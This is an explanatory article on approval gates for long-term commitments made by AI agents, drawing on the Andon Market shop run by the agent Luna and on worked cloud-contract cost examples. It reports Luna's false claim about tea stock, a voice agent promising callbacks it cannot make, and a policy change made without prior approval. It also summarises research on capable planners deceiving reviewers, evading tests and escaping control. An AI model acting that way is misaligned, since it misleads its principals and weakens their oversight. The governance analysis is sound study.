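# Approval gates for long-term commitments made by autonomous AI agents

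## Long-term commitments by AI agents and the parts of an approval gate

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. Companies have begun to let agents order goods, hire people and arrange services, and some of those acts bind the company for months or years. An approval gate is a point in the agent's work where a proposed act waits until someone with the power to refuse it has decided. Firms have long required similar approval before their employees sign contracts. The open question is which commitments by agents, if any, should need it.

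### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents run real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and put an agent named Luna in charge. The company had earlier worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which an agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. Luna also runs on Anthropic's Claude models. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna received $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, with instructions to open a store and turn a profit. Andon Labs wrote in its launch post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, that the agent was free to "do whatever it wanted" with the space.

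However, people made the largest known commitment in the project, a three-year lease on the premises signed by Andon Labs. Co-founder Axel Backlund told Leib (2026), in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, that he and his co-founder, Lukas Petersson, signed the lease and then gave Luna its instructions. Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’* relays a remark to USA TODAY in which Petersson treated the lease as the one exception to the agent's "full autonomy". The rent is about $7,500 a month, or roughly $270,000 over the term, which is nearly three times Luna's budget. Leib's article describes Luna as "locked into" the lease, but Andon Labs signed it and owes the rent.

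The commitments Luna made by itself are harder to establish, because much of the evidence comes from Luna. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in the agent's voice dated 13 days after the opening, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, consignment deals with artists (the shop displays the work and pays when it sells) and changes to staff schedules. It claims that no human approved any of these first. News Anyway reports that Luna also registered the business for rubbish and recycling collection and arranged the installation of a security system. To hire the staff, Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed about 20 people and sometimes made an offer after about three minutes of conversation, as Petersson told Leib, while the founders looked on without intervening.

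Some of these purchases were poor. By late April, Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock and taken $2,000 in sales. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports one of the mistakes in its title. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna also bought 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus 999 on the shop floor. None of this threatened the company, because the loss on surplus stock was limited to its purchase price.

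Other decisions went to a few people at Andon Labs whom Luna calls the Board. In an interview for Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said that it seeks approval for changes to store hours, big capital expenditures and policy shifts. Moneywise also reports that the company's operations team approves significant purchases, though neither account gives a spending threshold. Approval may be less strict in practice than Luna described. After security footage showed an employee using a phone during a slow period, Luna tightened the phone rules in the staff handbook. This was a policy shift by any ordinary definition, but Petersson's comment to NBC News ("We saw that and thought, wow, it feels dystopian") suggests that the founders learned of it afterwards.

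An agent's own account can also be unreliable more generally. Luna told NBC News why the shop stocked a particular brand of tea, then admitted in an email minutes later that the shop sold no tea.

The clearest case of human review is the shop's first dismissal, which Andon Labs reported in August 2026. Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. This looks like an approval gate, but according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna at first recommended a formal warning and moved to dismissal only after further prompting from a member of staff. Because the company helped shape the proposal it approved, the episode is weak evidence of what a reviewer would do with a proposal that the agent had reached alone.

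### Principals, horizons and exit costs

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and who bears the consequences. Andon Market's website gives Luna the title "Owner", but Andon Labs owns the shop through a subsidiary. Andon Labs also formally employs the staff, on guaranteed pay, so that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", as the launch post puts it (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Andon Labs is therefore Luna's principal, and anyone Luna hires becomes an Andon Labs employee.

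A commitment is an act that obliges the principal to do, pay or refrain from something later, or that makes alternatives harder to choose later. Its commitment horizon is how long it binds the principal. The lease has a horizon of 36 months, and the horizon of a greeting card order is the time the supplier gives the shop to pay.

The exit cost is what the principal would have to pay or give up to leave the commitment at a given moment, and it can fall or rise over time. Based on figures in etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), Luna had a little over $60,000 of its budget left by mid-September. The lease still had well over two years to run. The cost of leaving it then would have depended on its terms and on how soon the landlord could find another tenant, but a year later it would very likely have been lower because less rent would remain. An exit cost can rise when, for example, a company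 stores its records in one supplier's format, since each month of new records makes it harder to move.

An act is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would take effort or money out of proportion to the act. How long a commitment lasts is often a poor guide to whether it can be reversed. An agent can irreversibly delete the only copy of a customer database in a second, without signing anything. A rolling monthly contract may last ten years and remain cheap to leave throughout.

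The commitment horizon differs from the better-known "time horizon" that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates for AI models. METR's measure is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It is almost no guide to how long the result binds anyone. Accepting a three-year contract on a supplier's website is a two-minute task that even quite weak agents can do, whereas a week of research for an internal memo may commit the principal to nothing. Restricting an agent to short tasks therefore does not restrict how long its commitments last.

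### How an agent can bind its principal

Fixed-term contracts, such as leases, subscriptions and supply agreements, are the familiar kind of long-term commitment. They state how long they last and usually what it costs to leave early, so a rule can test them fairly easily.

Promises to people are vaguer. They include job offers, since an applicant may resign from another post because of one, and assurances that are not legally contracts. Wren, the voice agent that answers Andon Market's telephone on Luna's behalf, told customers that the shop would call them back, although the system cannot make outgoing calls. The Sherwood News reporter was waiting for one of those calls. Wren made the commitment during a conversation, and there was never anything resembling a request for approval.

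Some commitments need no other party. An agent might move a company's data to a new system, retire the old one, or commission building work that the next tenant would have to tear out. Nobody signs a fixed-term document, but reversing these actions may cost more than any contract the agent could have signed at the time.

An agent can also become committed through inaction, as when a subscription renews for another year because nobody cancelled it by the deadline. In a small example, Luna kept reordering bottled water until Leah Stamm, its main contact at Andon Labs, asked whether the shop needed it. Luna then cancelled the recurring order and offered tap water instead. An approval gate doesn't catch this kind of commitment on its own because it acts only on proposals, and the agent hasn't made one. Someone has to turn the approaching deadline into a proposal to renew or let the commitment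 lapse before the gate can act on it.

### A cloud contract for 36 months

Suppose an agent manages computing for a company, and a cloud provider offers the capacity the company needs either for 36 months at $10,000 a month or month to month at $13,000. Assume that the company cannot end the 36-month contract early or resell the capacity, that prices stay the same, and that interest is small enough to ignore.

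The long contract costs $360,000 whatever happens, while the cost of the monthly contract depends on how long the company needs the capacity.

| Months of need | 36-month contract | Month to month | Result of having signed for 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $360,000 | $156,000 | $204,000 worse |
| 24 | $360,000 | $312,000 | $48,000 worse |
| 28 | $360,000 | $364,000 | $4,000 better |
| 36 | $360,000 | $468,000 | $108,000 better |

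The two options break even after about 27.7 months ($360,000 ÷ $13,000). The exit cost of the long contract after *m* months is $10,000 × (36 − *m*), which is $240,000 after one year and $120,000 after two. The exit cost of the monthly contract never exceeds one month's payment.

The long contract makes sense for a company that is confident it will need the capacity for three years, since refusing it would give up $108,000. The right choice therefore depends on a forecast about the company's own future, and the agent may not know, for example, that the company plans to close the product line next spring.

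### What happens at a gate

Suppose that the agent prefers the 36-month contract and that the company has put a gate in its way. The sequence runs as follows.

1. The agent makes a proposal. It describes the act that it wants to take, with the terms, and does not take it. This step is only as strong as the controls behind it: if the agent holds credentials that let it sign alone, the gate depends on the agent's cooperation.
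2. A threshold test compares the proposal with a rule that determines which proposals stop. The rule might look at the total price, the commitment horizon, the exit cost or some mixture. Proposals below the threshold go ahead at once.
3. The system holds the proposal. The agent can carry on with other work, but the contract stays unsigned, and the wait has a price of its own if the provider's offer expires on Friday.
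4. The approving body receives information: what the contract would oblige the company to do, for how long, at what exit cost, and which alternatives exist. The agent will often have written this summary itself. If it leaves out the monthly offer, the reviewer sees a reasonable price for computing and has no way of knowing that there was a choice to make.
5. The approving body decides. It may be a manager, a committee, an outside authority or another AI system. It may also send the proposal back with a question, or ask the agent to seek a 12-month term.
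6. The system releases the act or refuses it. A release should cover the exact terms that the reviewer saw, so that a price change overnight means a fresh proposal. A refusal should leave the agent with something it is allowed to do, in this case to buy by the month, or the company may find itself with no capacity at all.
7. The system records the proposal, the information, the decision and the name of whoever made it. Without the record nobody can later work out whether the reviewers were any good, or notice that five modest approvals added up to one large commitment.

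The hold distinguishes a gate from several related controls, and Andon Market has examples of most of them. News Anyway describes how Andon Market's guardrail software monitors Luna by continuously comparing the agent's behaviour with its instructions and alerting staff when it breaks a rule. Monitoring works well when staff can step in before much harm is done, but by the time they receive an alert about a signed contract, they are already bound by it.

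A spending cap, such as Luna's $100,000 budget, can block some acts beforehand, but it limits only spending, and usually only immediate spending. In the cloud example, a cap of $12,000 a month would block the flexible contract at $13,000 but allow the one that binds the company for three years.

The bottled water order was caught in a review after the fact, and little was lost because the shop could cancel it. If the 36-month contract were reviewed the same way in its second month, there would still be $340,000 left to pay.

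A gate also differs from a general level of supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the user's role, from least to most agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. When the user is an approver, the agent plans and acts on its own but consults the user when it is stuck or when an action is consequential enough to need consent. When the user is an observer, they can do little more than watch the agent and switch it off. An approval gate for long commitments makes the principal an approver for one class of acts and can leave it an observer for everything else. For example, an agent could order greeting cards without approval but have to ask before signing a lease.

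Andon Labs has roughly this kind of mixed arrangement. Its profile on the site of its backer, Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage", but its people signed the lease and reviewed the dismissal. They have also pushed Luna to decide more on its own. Luna told Sherwood News that early on, when it was referring too many questions about prices and stock upwards, Stamm instructed it to do the analysis and make the decision itself.

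## Why a commitment's length might call for prior approval, and the case against

A company that signs a three-year contract gives up most of its chance to act on what it learns during those years. In economics, option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. The loss of that benefit is the main reason to treat a long commitment more cautiously than a short one, although it doesn't settle who should decide.

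### Option value

Economists first worked out the idea for land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered a wilderness area that someone could develop now or later. Development destroys the wilderness for good, while waiting keeps both choices open. If people will later find out what the wilderness is worth, waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

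Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result with the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are neutral about risk, meaning that they value a sure $100 and a 50% chance of $200 equally.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the value of waiting with a forest that could become farmland. The value of the crops is known, but the forest may or may not contain valuable genetic information. An owner who waits to find out can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it proves to be worth little. Waiting is therefore never worse than promising today to preserve the forest forever, and it may be better than clearing it today. Waiting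 has this advantage only if the outcome is uncertain, the act is hard to undo, and information will arrive in time to be useful.

Dixit and Pindyck developed the same reasoning for companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by analogy with financial options. A firm that builds a factory spends the construction money and also loses the option of building later with better information. Dixit and Pindyck count that lost option as part of the factory's cost.

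Estimates of how much option value matters differ widely. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that it affected the decision much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. By contrast, Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, and found that the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of the average amount respondents would pay. For a contract, the importance of option value depends on the prices and on how likely the company's needs are to change.

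### The cloud contract with a year to learn

Suppose the company in the cloud example will know after 12 months whether it needs the capacity for the remaining 24. It can sign the 36-month contract now at $10,000 a month, or it can pay $13,000 a month for a year and then, if it still needs the capacity, sign for 24 months at $10,000 a month. The other assumptions are unchanged.

Let *q* be the chance that the need ends after the first year. Signing now costs $360,000 either way. Waiting costs $156,000 for the first year, plus another $240,000 if the need continues, so its expected cost is:

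$156,000 + (1 − *q*) × $240,000 = $396,000 − $240,000*q*

| Chance that the need ends (*q*) | Sign for 36 months now | Wait a year (expected cost) | Expected gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $360,000 | $396,000 | −$36,000 |
| 10% | $360,000 | $372,000 | −$12,000 |
| 15% | $360,000 | $360,000 | $0 |
| 30% | $360,000 | $324,000 | $36,000 |
| 50% | $360,000 | $276,000 | $84,000 |

Waiting adds $36,000 in monthly charges whether or not the need ends, but saves $240,000 if it does. Signing now is therefore cheaper only if *q*, the probability that the need ends, is below 15%.

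An agent could get this decision wrong even if its arithmetic is correct. If *q* is 30%, the company will need the capacity for 28.8 months on average, just past the break-even point of 27.7 months, so an agent that compares the two figures will sign. This overlooks the option of signing later, once the company knows more, and the mistake has an expected cost of $36,000. Henry described this effect. An agent that works with the average would sign at any *q* up to about 35%, more than twice the correct limit.

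However, almost every long commitment involves some option value, including good ones. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates two measures that people often confuse. The quasi-option value, which comes from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. In the cloud example it is $240,000*q*, or $24,000 if *q* is 10%. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net gain from being able to wait, compared with the best choice if the company had to decide now or never. At the same *q* it is zero, because the $24,000 doesn't cover the $36,000 in extra monthly charges. A reviewer who refused every contract with a positive quasi-option value would refuse many that the company should sign.

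A longer contract makes a mistake more expensive. If the company could sign for 24 months at the same monthly price, signing now would be cheaper at any *q* below 30%. For a 60-month contract, the limit would fall to 7.5%. The company therefore needs to be much more confident in its forecast to sign for five years than to sign for two.

This depends on the company being unable to leave. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, a paper on the theory of investment, finds that uncertainty has no effect on the timing of an investment that the investor can reverse. A rolling monthly contract therefore hardly requires a forecast. Most commitments are partly reversible, so the labels "reversible" and "irreversible" describe them badly. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction.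 For contracts, the exit cost in dollars is usually more informative than either label.

### Whether a reviewer would forecast better

These calculations don't show that a manager would estimate *q* better than the agent. The agent may have read every usage record and compared more offers than a manager has time for. The manager may know that the company plans to close the product line, but it could be easier to tell the agent than to review its contracts. Review is more clearly useful when the company can't share what it knows, for example during secret merger talks, or when the agent tends to be overconfident.

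A reviewer can save or lose the company a substantial amount. Suppose the agent puts *q* at 5% when it is really 40%. A reviewer who knows this and insists on the monthly contract saves the company an expected $60,000. If the agent's 5% was right and the reviewer insists on waiting, the company loses an expected $24,000.

Waiting for approval also differs from waiting that creates option value, though the two are easy to confuse. According to the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, delay can only help if the later decision will be better informed or the action itself will have become more worthwhile. The delay from a gate does neither, because it lasts hours or days and the company won't learn for a year whether it still needs the capacity. The gate helps if the manager already knows something relevant, or notices that the monthly contract would be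 a better choice.

### Models, responsibility and late errors

Other arguments for approval hold even if the reviewer is no better at forecasting than the agent. One is that a 36-month contract is likely to outlast the model that chose it. AI developers release new models several times a year, and a company can change its agent's instructions at any time. An agent told to reduce the monthly bill has good reason to prefer $10,000 a month to $13,000. If the company later decides it wants flexibility instead, it can quickly rewrite the instruction, but it still has to pay for the rest of the contract.

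Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) warns that agents working with less human oversight have more room to misread what their users intend. A long contract can make one misreading last for years. But employees also sign contracts and then leave, and companies manage by keeping records and handing the contracts to someone else. The argument for prior approval is therefore strongest when the instructions are temporary or vague and the reviewer knows they are.

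Another argument for prior approval is that someone has to answer for the commitment. *Governing AI Agents (2025)* applies the law and economics of human agents to AI, and argues that incentive design, monitoring and enforcement have no simple equivalents for AI agents. A purchasing manager who signs a ruinous contract may lose a bonus or a job, and knows this when deciding whether to sign. A company can switch off its AI agent, but it is unclear whether that prospect would make the agent more careful.

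Approval makes a named person responsible for the contract. A company could also do this without a gate, by making one manager responsible for everything the agent signs. With a gate, though, the manager has seen the terms beforehand and can't later claim ignorance. This matters little unless the manager had the time and information to refuse.

Finally, an error may become visible only after leaving has become expensive. Suppose a supplier stores the company's records in its own format, and moving elsewhere costs $5,000 plus $3,000 for each month of records. Leaving costs $14,000 if the company notices the problem after three months, but $77,000 if it notices after two years. Luna's surplus stock at Andon Market was a much easier mistake to manage because the unsold goods were visible within weeks.

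The argument is weaker for fixed-term contracts, where the exit cost usually falls over time. It also depends on a reviewer being able to see the problem at the start. A reviewer can ask on the first day how the company would export its records, but cannot detect a fault that the supplier will introduce in an update the following year.

### Proposals to restrict planning itself

Some researchers want much stronger restrictions on agents that plan far ahead. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". They also want strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents.

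Cohen and colleagues begin with reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that earn it more reward. If a very capable system aims to maximise its reward over a long period, and people may at some point withhold that reward, the system would do better if it could stop them from interfering. It therefore has an incentive to deceive people or remove them from the process. They argue that long-term planning agents more generally have the same incentive.

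Cohen and colleagues don't expect testing to solve the problem. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, describes the dilemma that testers might have to give a system a real opportunity to escape human control to find out whether it would. A capable system might also recognise an artificial test and behave well until it was over. Cohen and colleagues therefore want governments to act before anyone builds such systems, including through mandatory reporting and controls on production.

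The proposal depends on identifying which systems are too capable. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025), the only specific criterion Cohen and colleagues suggest is the amount of computing used in training. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, considers this inadequate because agents gain much of their reasoning ability from computing they use after training, while working on a task.

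Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human intervention. Developers first restrict the agent to individually acceptable actions, such as searching the web or writing a document. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, the agent may take *T* actions in a row. If it hasn't finished by then, it can consult a human and continue under careful supervision.

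Under one version of the scheme, a developer would give a regulator a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The regulator would decide whether to allow deployment. The agent could count its own actions and stop at the limit, and developers who broke the rules could face legal penalties.

If approval depends on counting actions, nobody has to observe the whole state of the world to decide whether the agent is about to do something dangerous. But the evidence would be difficult to collect, because an agent with 100 permitted actions has 10²⁰ possible sequences of ten steps. Developers could test only a tiny sample and would have to assume the rest were similar. Osogami presents the scheme as a baseline for further research and acknowledges that it has no solution for agents that happen to act together without coordinating.

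Limiting an agent's planning addresses a different problem from requiring approval for its commitments. The number of actions an agent takes and the length of its task are both poor guides to how long the result binds anyone. Signing the 36-month cloud contract, for example, might take only three actions. A developer could remove signing from the agent's permitted actions, but that would block short contracts as well as long ones.

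An approval gate mainly guards against bad bargains, misread instructions and incomplete forecasts, whereas Cohen and colleagues worry about an agent that would deceive its reviewer or find a way around the gate. If they are right about very capable planners, a manager reading the agent's own summary of a contract would be little protection. But a ban on such planners would not stop a simple purchasing agent from signing a poor three-year deal.

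### The value of binding oneself

The case against approval starts with the benefits of long commitments. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), showed that a government can do worse by keeping its freedom to choose the best policy at each moment. One example is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government might announce that it will not pay for flood defences, but people build anyway because they expect that once the houses are there, protecting them will be the best policy. A government that could bind itself to refuse would end up with fewer houses in danger.

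Companies benefit from binding themselves for similar reasons. If the firm in the cloud example only says it intends to stay for 36 months, the provider has little reason to offer the lower price, since the firm would leave as soon as it found something cheaper. The discount of $3,000 a month is payment for giving up the freedom to leave. Andon Labs similarly guaranteed the pay of the shop's employees, and that guarantee is worth something to them only because the company can't withdraw it whenever sales are poor.

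This is a good objection to a rule that agents should always keep their principal's options open, but a weaker one to a gate, because a contract binds the company just as firmly after a manager approves it. Even so, managers may refuse too often, because everyone can see who approved a contract that turns out badly, while the savings a refused contract would have brought don't appear in any accounts.

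### Delay and false reassurance

Approval also takes time. If the provider keeps its offer open, a week's delay in the cloud example costs about $700 in higher monthly charges. If the offer expires and never returns, a company with a 5% chance of no longer needing the capacity after a year would expect to pay a total of $452,400 on monthly terms, which is $92,400 more than under the contract it missed.

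Waiting may also close off choices. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover, but damage from warming in the meantime is also hard to reverse. Similarly, a company that delays buying computing capacity may find that another customer has taken it. A gate can reduce these losses by setting a decision deadline and letting the agent buy by the month while it waits, although this works only if a short-term alternative exists.

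Another objection is that a gate may make a company feel safer than it is. Suppose a company lets its agent sign contracts worth up to $50,000 without review, then introduces approval and raises the limit to $400,000. If the reviewer refuses only one in five bad proposals, and the agent makes bad proposals as often as before, each at the limit, the expected loss per bad proposal rises from $50,000 to $320,000. The company would have been safer with no gate and the old limit. The objection applies most strongly to companies that expand an agent's powers before measuring how well their reviewers perform.

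*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) raises a more general concern about approval rules, advising policymakers that it is too early to mandate particular patterns of interaction between people and agents. Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users move from approving individual actions towards monitoring the agent and interrupting it. Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that rules should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively.

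Anthropic's warning against prescribing one form of oversight doesn't rule out all approval gates. Its example is approval of every action, and a gate for long commitments would stop far fewer actions. Its preferred alternative also works less well for contracts, since a user can often undo a coding agent's poor change but not a purchasing agent's signature. The warning still applies to laws on long commitments, because a legal requirement for human approval might prevent a company from using an exit clause that protects it better.

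### Exit clauses, caps, liability and insurance

An exit clause lets the company leave early for a fixed price. A company could forbid its agents to sign long contracts without one, or a law could require such clauses. Suppose the 36-month cloud contract allowed the company to leave after a year for three months' payments. If the need ended, the company would pay $150,000, compared with $156,000 for a year of monthly charges. If the need continued, it would pay $360,000, compared with $396,000 for waiting and signing later. Signing now would be cheaper whatever the value of *q*, so a reviewer's forecast would not change the choice.

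The provider would probably charge for this flexibility. If it raised the price to $11,000 a month, with an exit fee of $33,000, the advantage over waiting would disappear. The two options would cost the same if the need continued, and leaving after a year would cost $9,000 more than having paid by the month. An exit clause is still an attractive alternative to review for standard services, because providers can resell the capacity. It helps little with a custom-built machine that nobody else wants, or when an agent has deleted the company's data.

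A cap can limit the damage without anyone reviewing each contract. It needs to cover all the payments the company can't avoid, not just monthly spending. With a cap of $50,000 on unavoidable future payments, the agent could buy by the month but couldn't sign for 36 months. A cap works instantly and at any hour, but it also blocks the long contract when the company is certain to need the capacity, a case where an approver could make an exception.

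Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, instead propose limiting an agent's "agency", measured by how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. They would look for these properties in the model's internal activity and adjust them with "agency sliders". Regulators could then set a ceiling for all agents and stricter limits for sensitive industries. This might prevent some dangerous behaviour, but an agent that scored low on every measure could still accept a three-year contract if its instructions allowed it.

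Liability makes someone pay for harm after it occurs. It has little extra effect when a company's own agent signs a bad contract, because the company already bears the loss. Making the agent's developer share the loss could encourage better design, but it could also lead the company to take less care. A court would also have to decide whether the contract was unreasonable when the agent signed it or just turned out badly.

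Insurance would spread the loss, and insurers could reward caution with lower premiums. Boddy and Joseph suggest that insurers charge more for agents with a high level of agency, particularly in sensitive fields, unless the firms using them add safety mechanisms. Their method for scoring agency still needs testing, so insurers can't yet rely on it. For long commitments, an insurer could more easily base the premium on the total a company would owe if it had to leave all of its agents' contracts tomorrow. The insurer might also offer a discount to companies that require approval above a certain amount, which would encourage the use of gates.

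## How to decide which commitments must wait for approval

A company can set a rough threshold for approval by comparing the cost of a review with its likely savings. If a manager reviews every proposed commitment, the company will spend more on reviewing small orders than it saves, but without any reviews it will sometimes be stuck with a contract that a manager would have refused.

### The review test

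Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is bad, meaning that a well-informed person would have refused it at the time. (A sensible contract that later turns out badly doesn't count.) Let *L* be the loss that the company avoids by refusing a bad proposal, and *c* the catch rate, which is the share of bad proposals that the reviewer refuses. Review then saves *p* × *c* × *L* on average. It costs *R*, mainly the reviewer's time, plus *D*, the expected cost of delay and of refusing good proposals. It is worthwhile when:

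*p* × *c* × *L* > *R* + *D*

In the cloud example, assume that 5% of the agent's proposals are bad and that the reviewer catches half of them. Assume also that each review costs $1,300: $300 for a manager's time, $700 for a week's delay and $300 for the occasional refusal of a good contract.

Suppose the company discovers an error in the 36-month contract after 12 months. It still owes $240,000, so review is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × $240,000 = $6,000, well above its cost. On the monthly plan, the company can lose at most one payment of $13,000 before it cancels, so review is worth $325. Even a reviewer who caught every bad proposal would save only $650 on average.

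The $6,000 is a little too high, because a company that refused the long contract would pay $36,000 more for its first year on monthly terms. Subtracting that $36,000 lowers *L* to $204,000 and the value of review to $5,100, which doesn't change the decision.

Review breaks even when *L* is $52,000 ($1,300 ÷ 0.025). At $10,000 a month, that equals 5.2 months of payments still owed when someone finds the error. Reviewing the 36-month contract is therefore worthwhile unless its errors tend to go unnoticed until about the 31st month.

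The result depends on how often the agent's proposals are bad. If only 1% were bad, reviewing the long contract would be worth $1,200, slightly less than it costs. The catch rate matters less here, since at *p* = 5% review would pay for itself even if the reviewer caught just 11% of bad proposals. A company should still measure the catch rate, because a careless reviewer may catch almost nothing.

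Wrong refusals can do more damage than a low catch rate. If a refusal leaves the company on monthly terms for all 36 months, it costs $108,000. The $300 allowance is therefore enough only if the reviewer wrongly refuses no more than about one good contract in 340. At one in 20, wrong refusals would cost an average of $5,130 per review, and the company would do better without the gate. A reviewer can avoid much of this cost by sending a doubtful contract back with a question and refusing it only if the answer is poor.

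### Length, price and exit cost

Nobody knows *L* when the agent makes its proposal, so the threshold has to use something the company can check in advance. The table compares three possible triggers. The two that use money have the break-even figure of $52,000 as their limit.

| Proposal | Longer than 12 months | Total price above $52,000 | Exit cost above $52,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud capacity for 36 months at $10,000 a month | Stops | Stops | Stops |
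| Cloud capacity month to month at $13,000 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Ten-year storage contract at $2,000 a month, with a month's notice to cancel | Stops | Stops | Passes |
| Deleting the only copy of a customer database that would cost $500,000 to rebuild | Passes | Passes | Stops |

Judging commitments by their length gives the wrong answer for the last two. The company can leave the storage contract for $2,000, so reviewing it is worth about $50, whereas reviewing the deletion is worth $12,500. Judging by total price leads to the same two mistakes, because the total includes payments the company can avoid and leaves out losses that never appear on an invoice.

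Exit cost works better because it is close to *L*, but the company has to measure it at the right time. If the company used only the exit cost on the first day, the record-storage contract from the previous section would go through without approval, even though its exit cost rises from $5,000 to $77,000 in two years. It is safer to use the highest exit cost at any time during the contract, or the exit cost by the time similar errors have usually been found.

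Irreversibility is a useful trigger for approval when nobody can estimate what undoing an act would cost. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should hold back, points out that an early irreversible action can limit the corrections available later in a task, so the harm from a wrong action includes its effect on later steps. If an agent retires a company's old accounting system before anyone has tested the new one, staff will have to fix every later fault without the old system to fall back on. But requiring approval for every irreversible act would hold up many trivial ones, such as sending an email.

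### Novelty and the agent's own confidence

Novelty is a better guide to *p*, the chance that a proposal is bad, than to *L*, the loss if it is. An agent is more likely to make a mistake with a kind of contract it has never handled, but the mistake hardly matters if the contract is for $40 of tea. Novelty is therefore better for adjusting a money threshold than for replacing it. If 20% of proposals in an unfamiliar category are bad, the break-even loss falls from $52,000 to $13,000. For a routine category with a 1% error rate, it rises to $260,000.

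*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), a textbook on building agents, suggests detecting novelty by measuring how far the current situation is from the most similar one in the agent's memory. The agent would pause for a check when the distance is large. This method could miss a contract that looks familiar except for one unusual clause.

An agent could also estimate how likely it is to be wrong and apply the review test itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for this. The agent should refer a decision to a human when its confidence falls below 1 minus the cost of the human's time divided by the cost of an error. They treat the human's answer as correct by definition, so the rule has no catch rate. With a catch rate and the cost of delay included, the minimum confidence becomes:

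1 − (*R* + *D*) ÷ (*c* × *L*)

An agent must be at least 80% sure of its choice to buy the monthly plan without approval, and about 98.9% sure to sign the 36-month contract. An agent that is 95% sure can therefore buy the monthly plan on its own but has to ask before signing the contract.

But agents often misjudge their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each model predicted the decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or refer the case to a human. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. In the cloud example, an agent that is right 95% of the time but puts its confidence at 99% would sign the 36-month contract without asking.

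The models also differed in how much confidence they required to decide a case without referring it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini referred about half of the cases when the stated accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same developer, did so at 91%. A company that changed models could therefore alter its approval threshold without noticing.

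DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one of the smaller models to work out the expected cost of an error. It then made almost every choice correctly, including on a type of decision it had not seen in training, but only when it was told the likely accuracy. Without that information, it made up figures and its score fell to about 84%.

These were yes-or-no predictions with a known answer, and newer models may judge themselves better. Long contracts are harder to judge, because the company may not learn for years whether the agent was right. A company that wants to use an agent's confidence to decide what gets reviewed should take the error rate from its own records of similar contracts, if it has enough. It could send a proposal to review when the agent is unsure, but it shouldn't exempt a large one because the agent is confident.

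### Counting what the company owes

An approval threshold, like a spending cap, has to apply to the least the company would have to pay if it left at the first opportunity, not just to the first invoice. That minimum is $360,000 for the long contract and $13,000 for the monthly plan.

This total should include penalties when they are part of the cheapest way to exit the contract. With the exit clause from the previous section, the 36-month contract would count as $150,000, including the $30,000 fee. Some contracts also require the company to cover the supplier's legal losses without limit. An unlimited sum can't be added to a total, so these contracts should wait for approval whatever their price.

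Automatic renewals are harder to count. Suppose a 12-month contract at $4,000 a month renews for another year unless the company gives notice. The initial commitment is $48,000, just under the limit. The company can count only that amount if someone has made sure that a new proposal will be made at the notice deadline. If nobody is watching the deadline, the company should count at least one renewal from the start, for a total of at least $96,000.

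How much an option adds to a commitment depends on who can use it. If the company may extend the contract at a fixed price, the option adds only what the company pays for it. If the supplier may require the company to stay for another two years, those two years count in full, because the company can't refuse them.

### Adding up linked contracts

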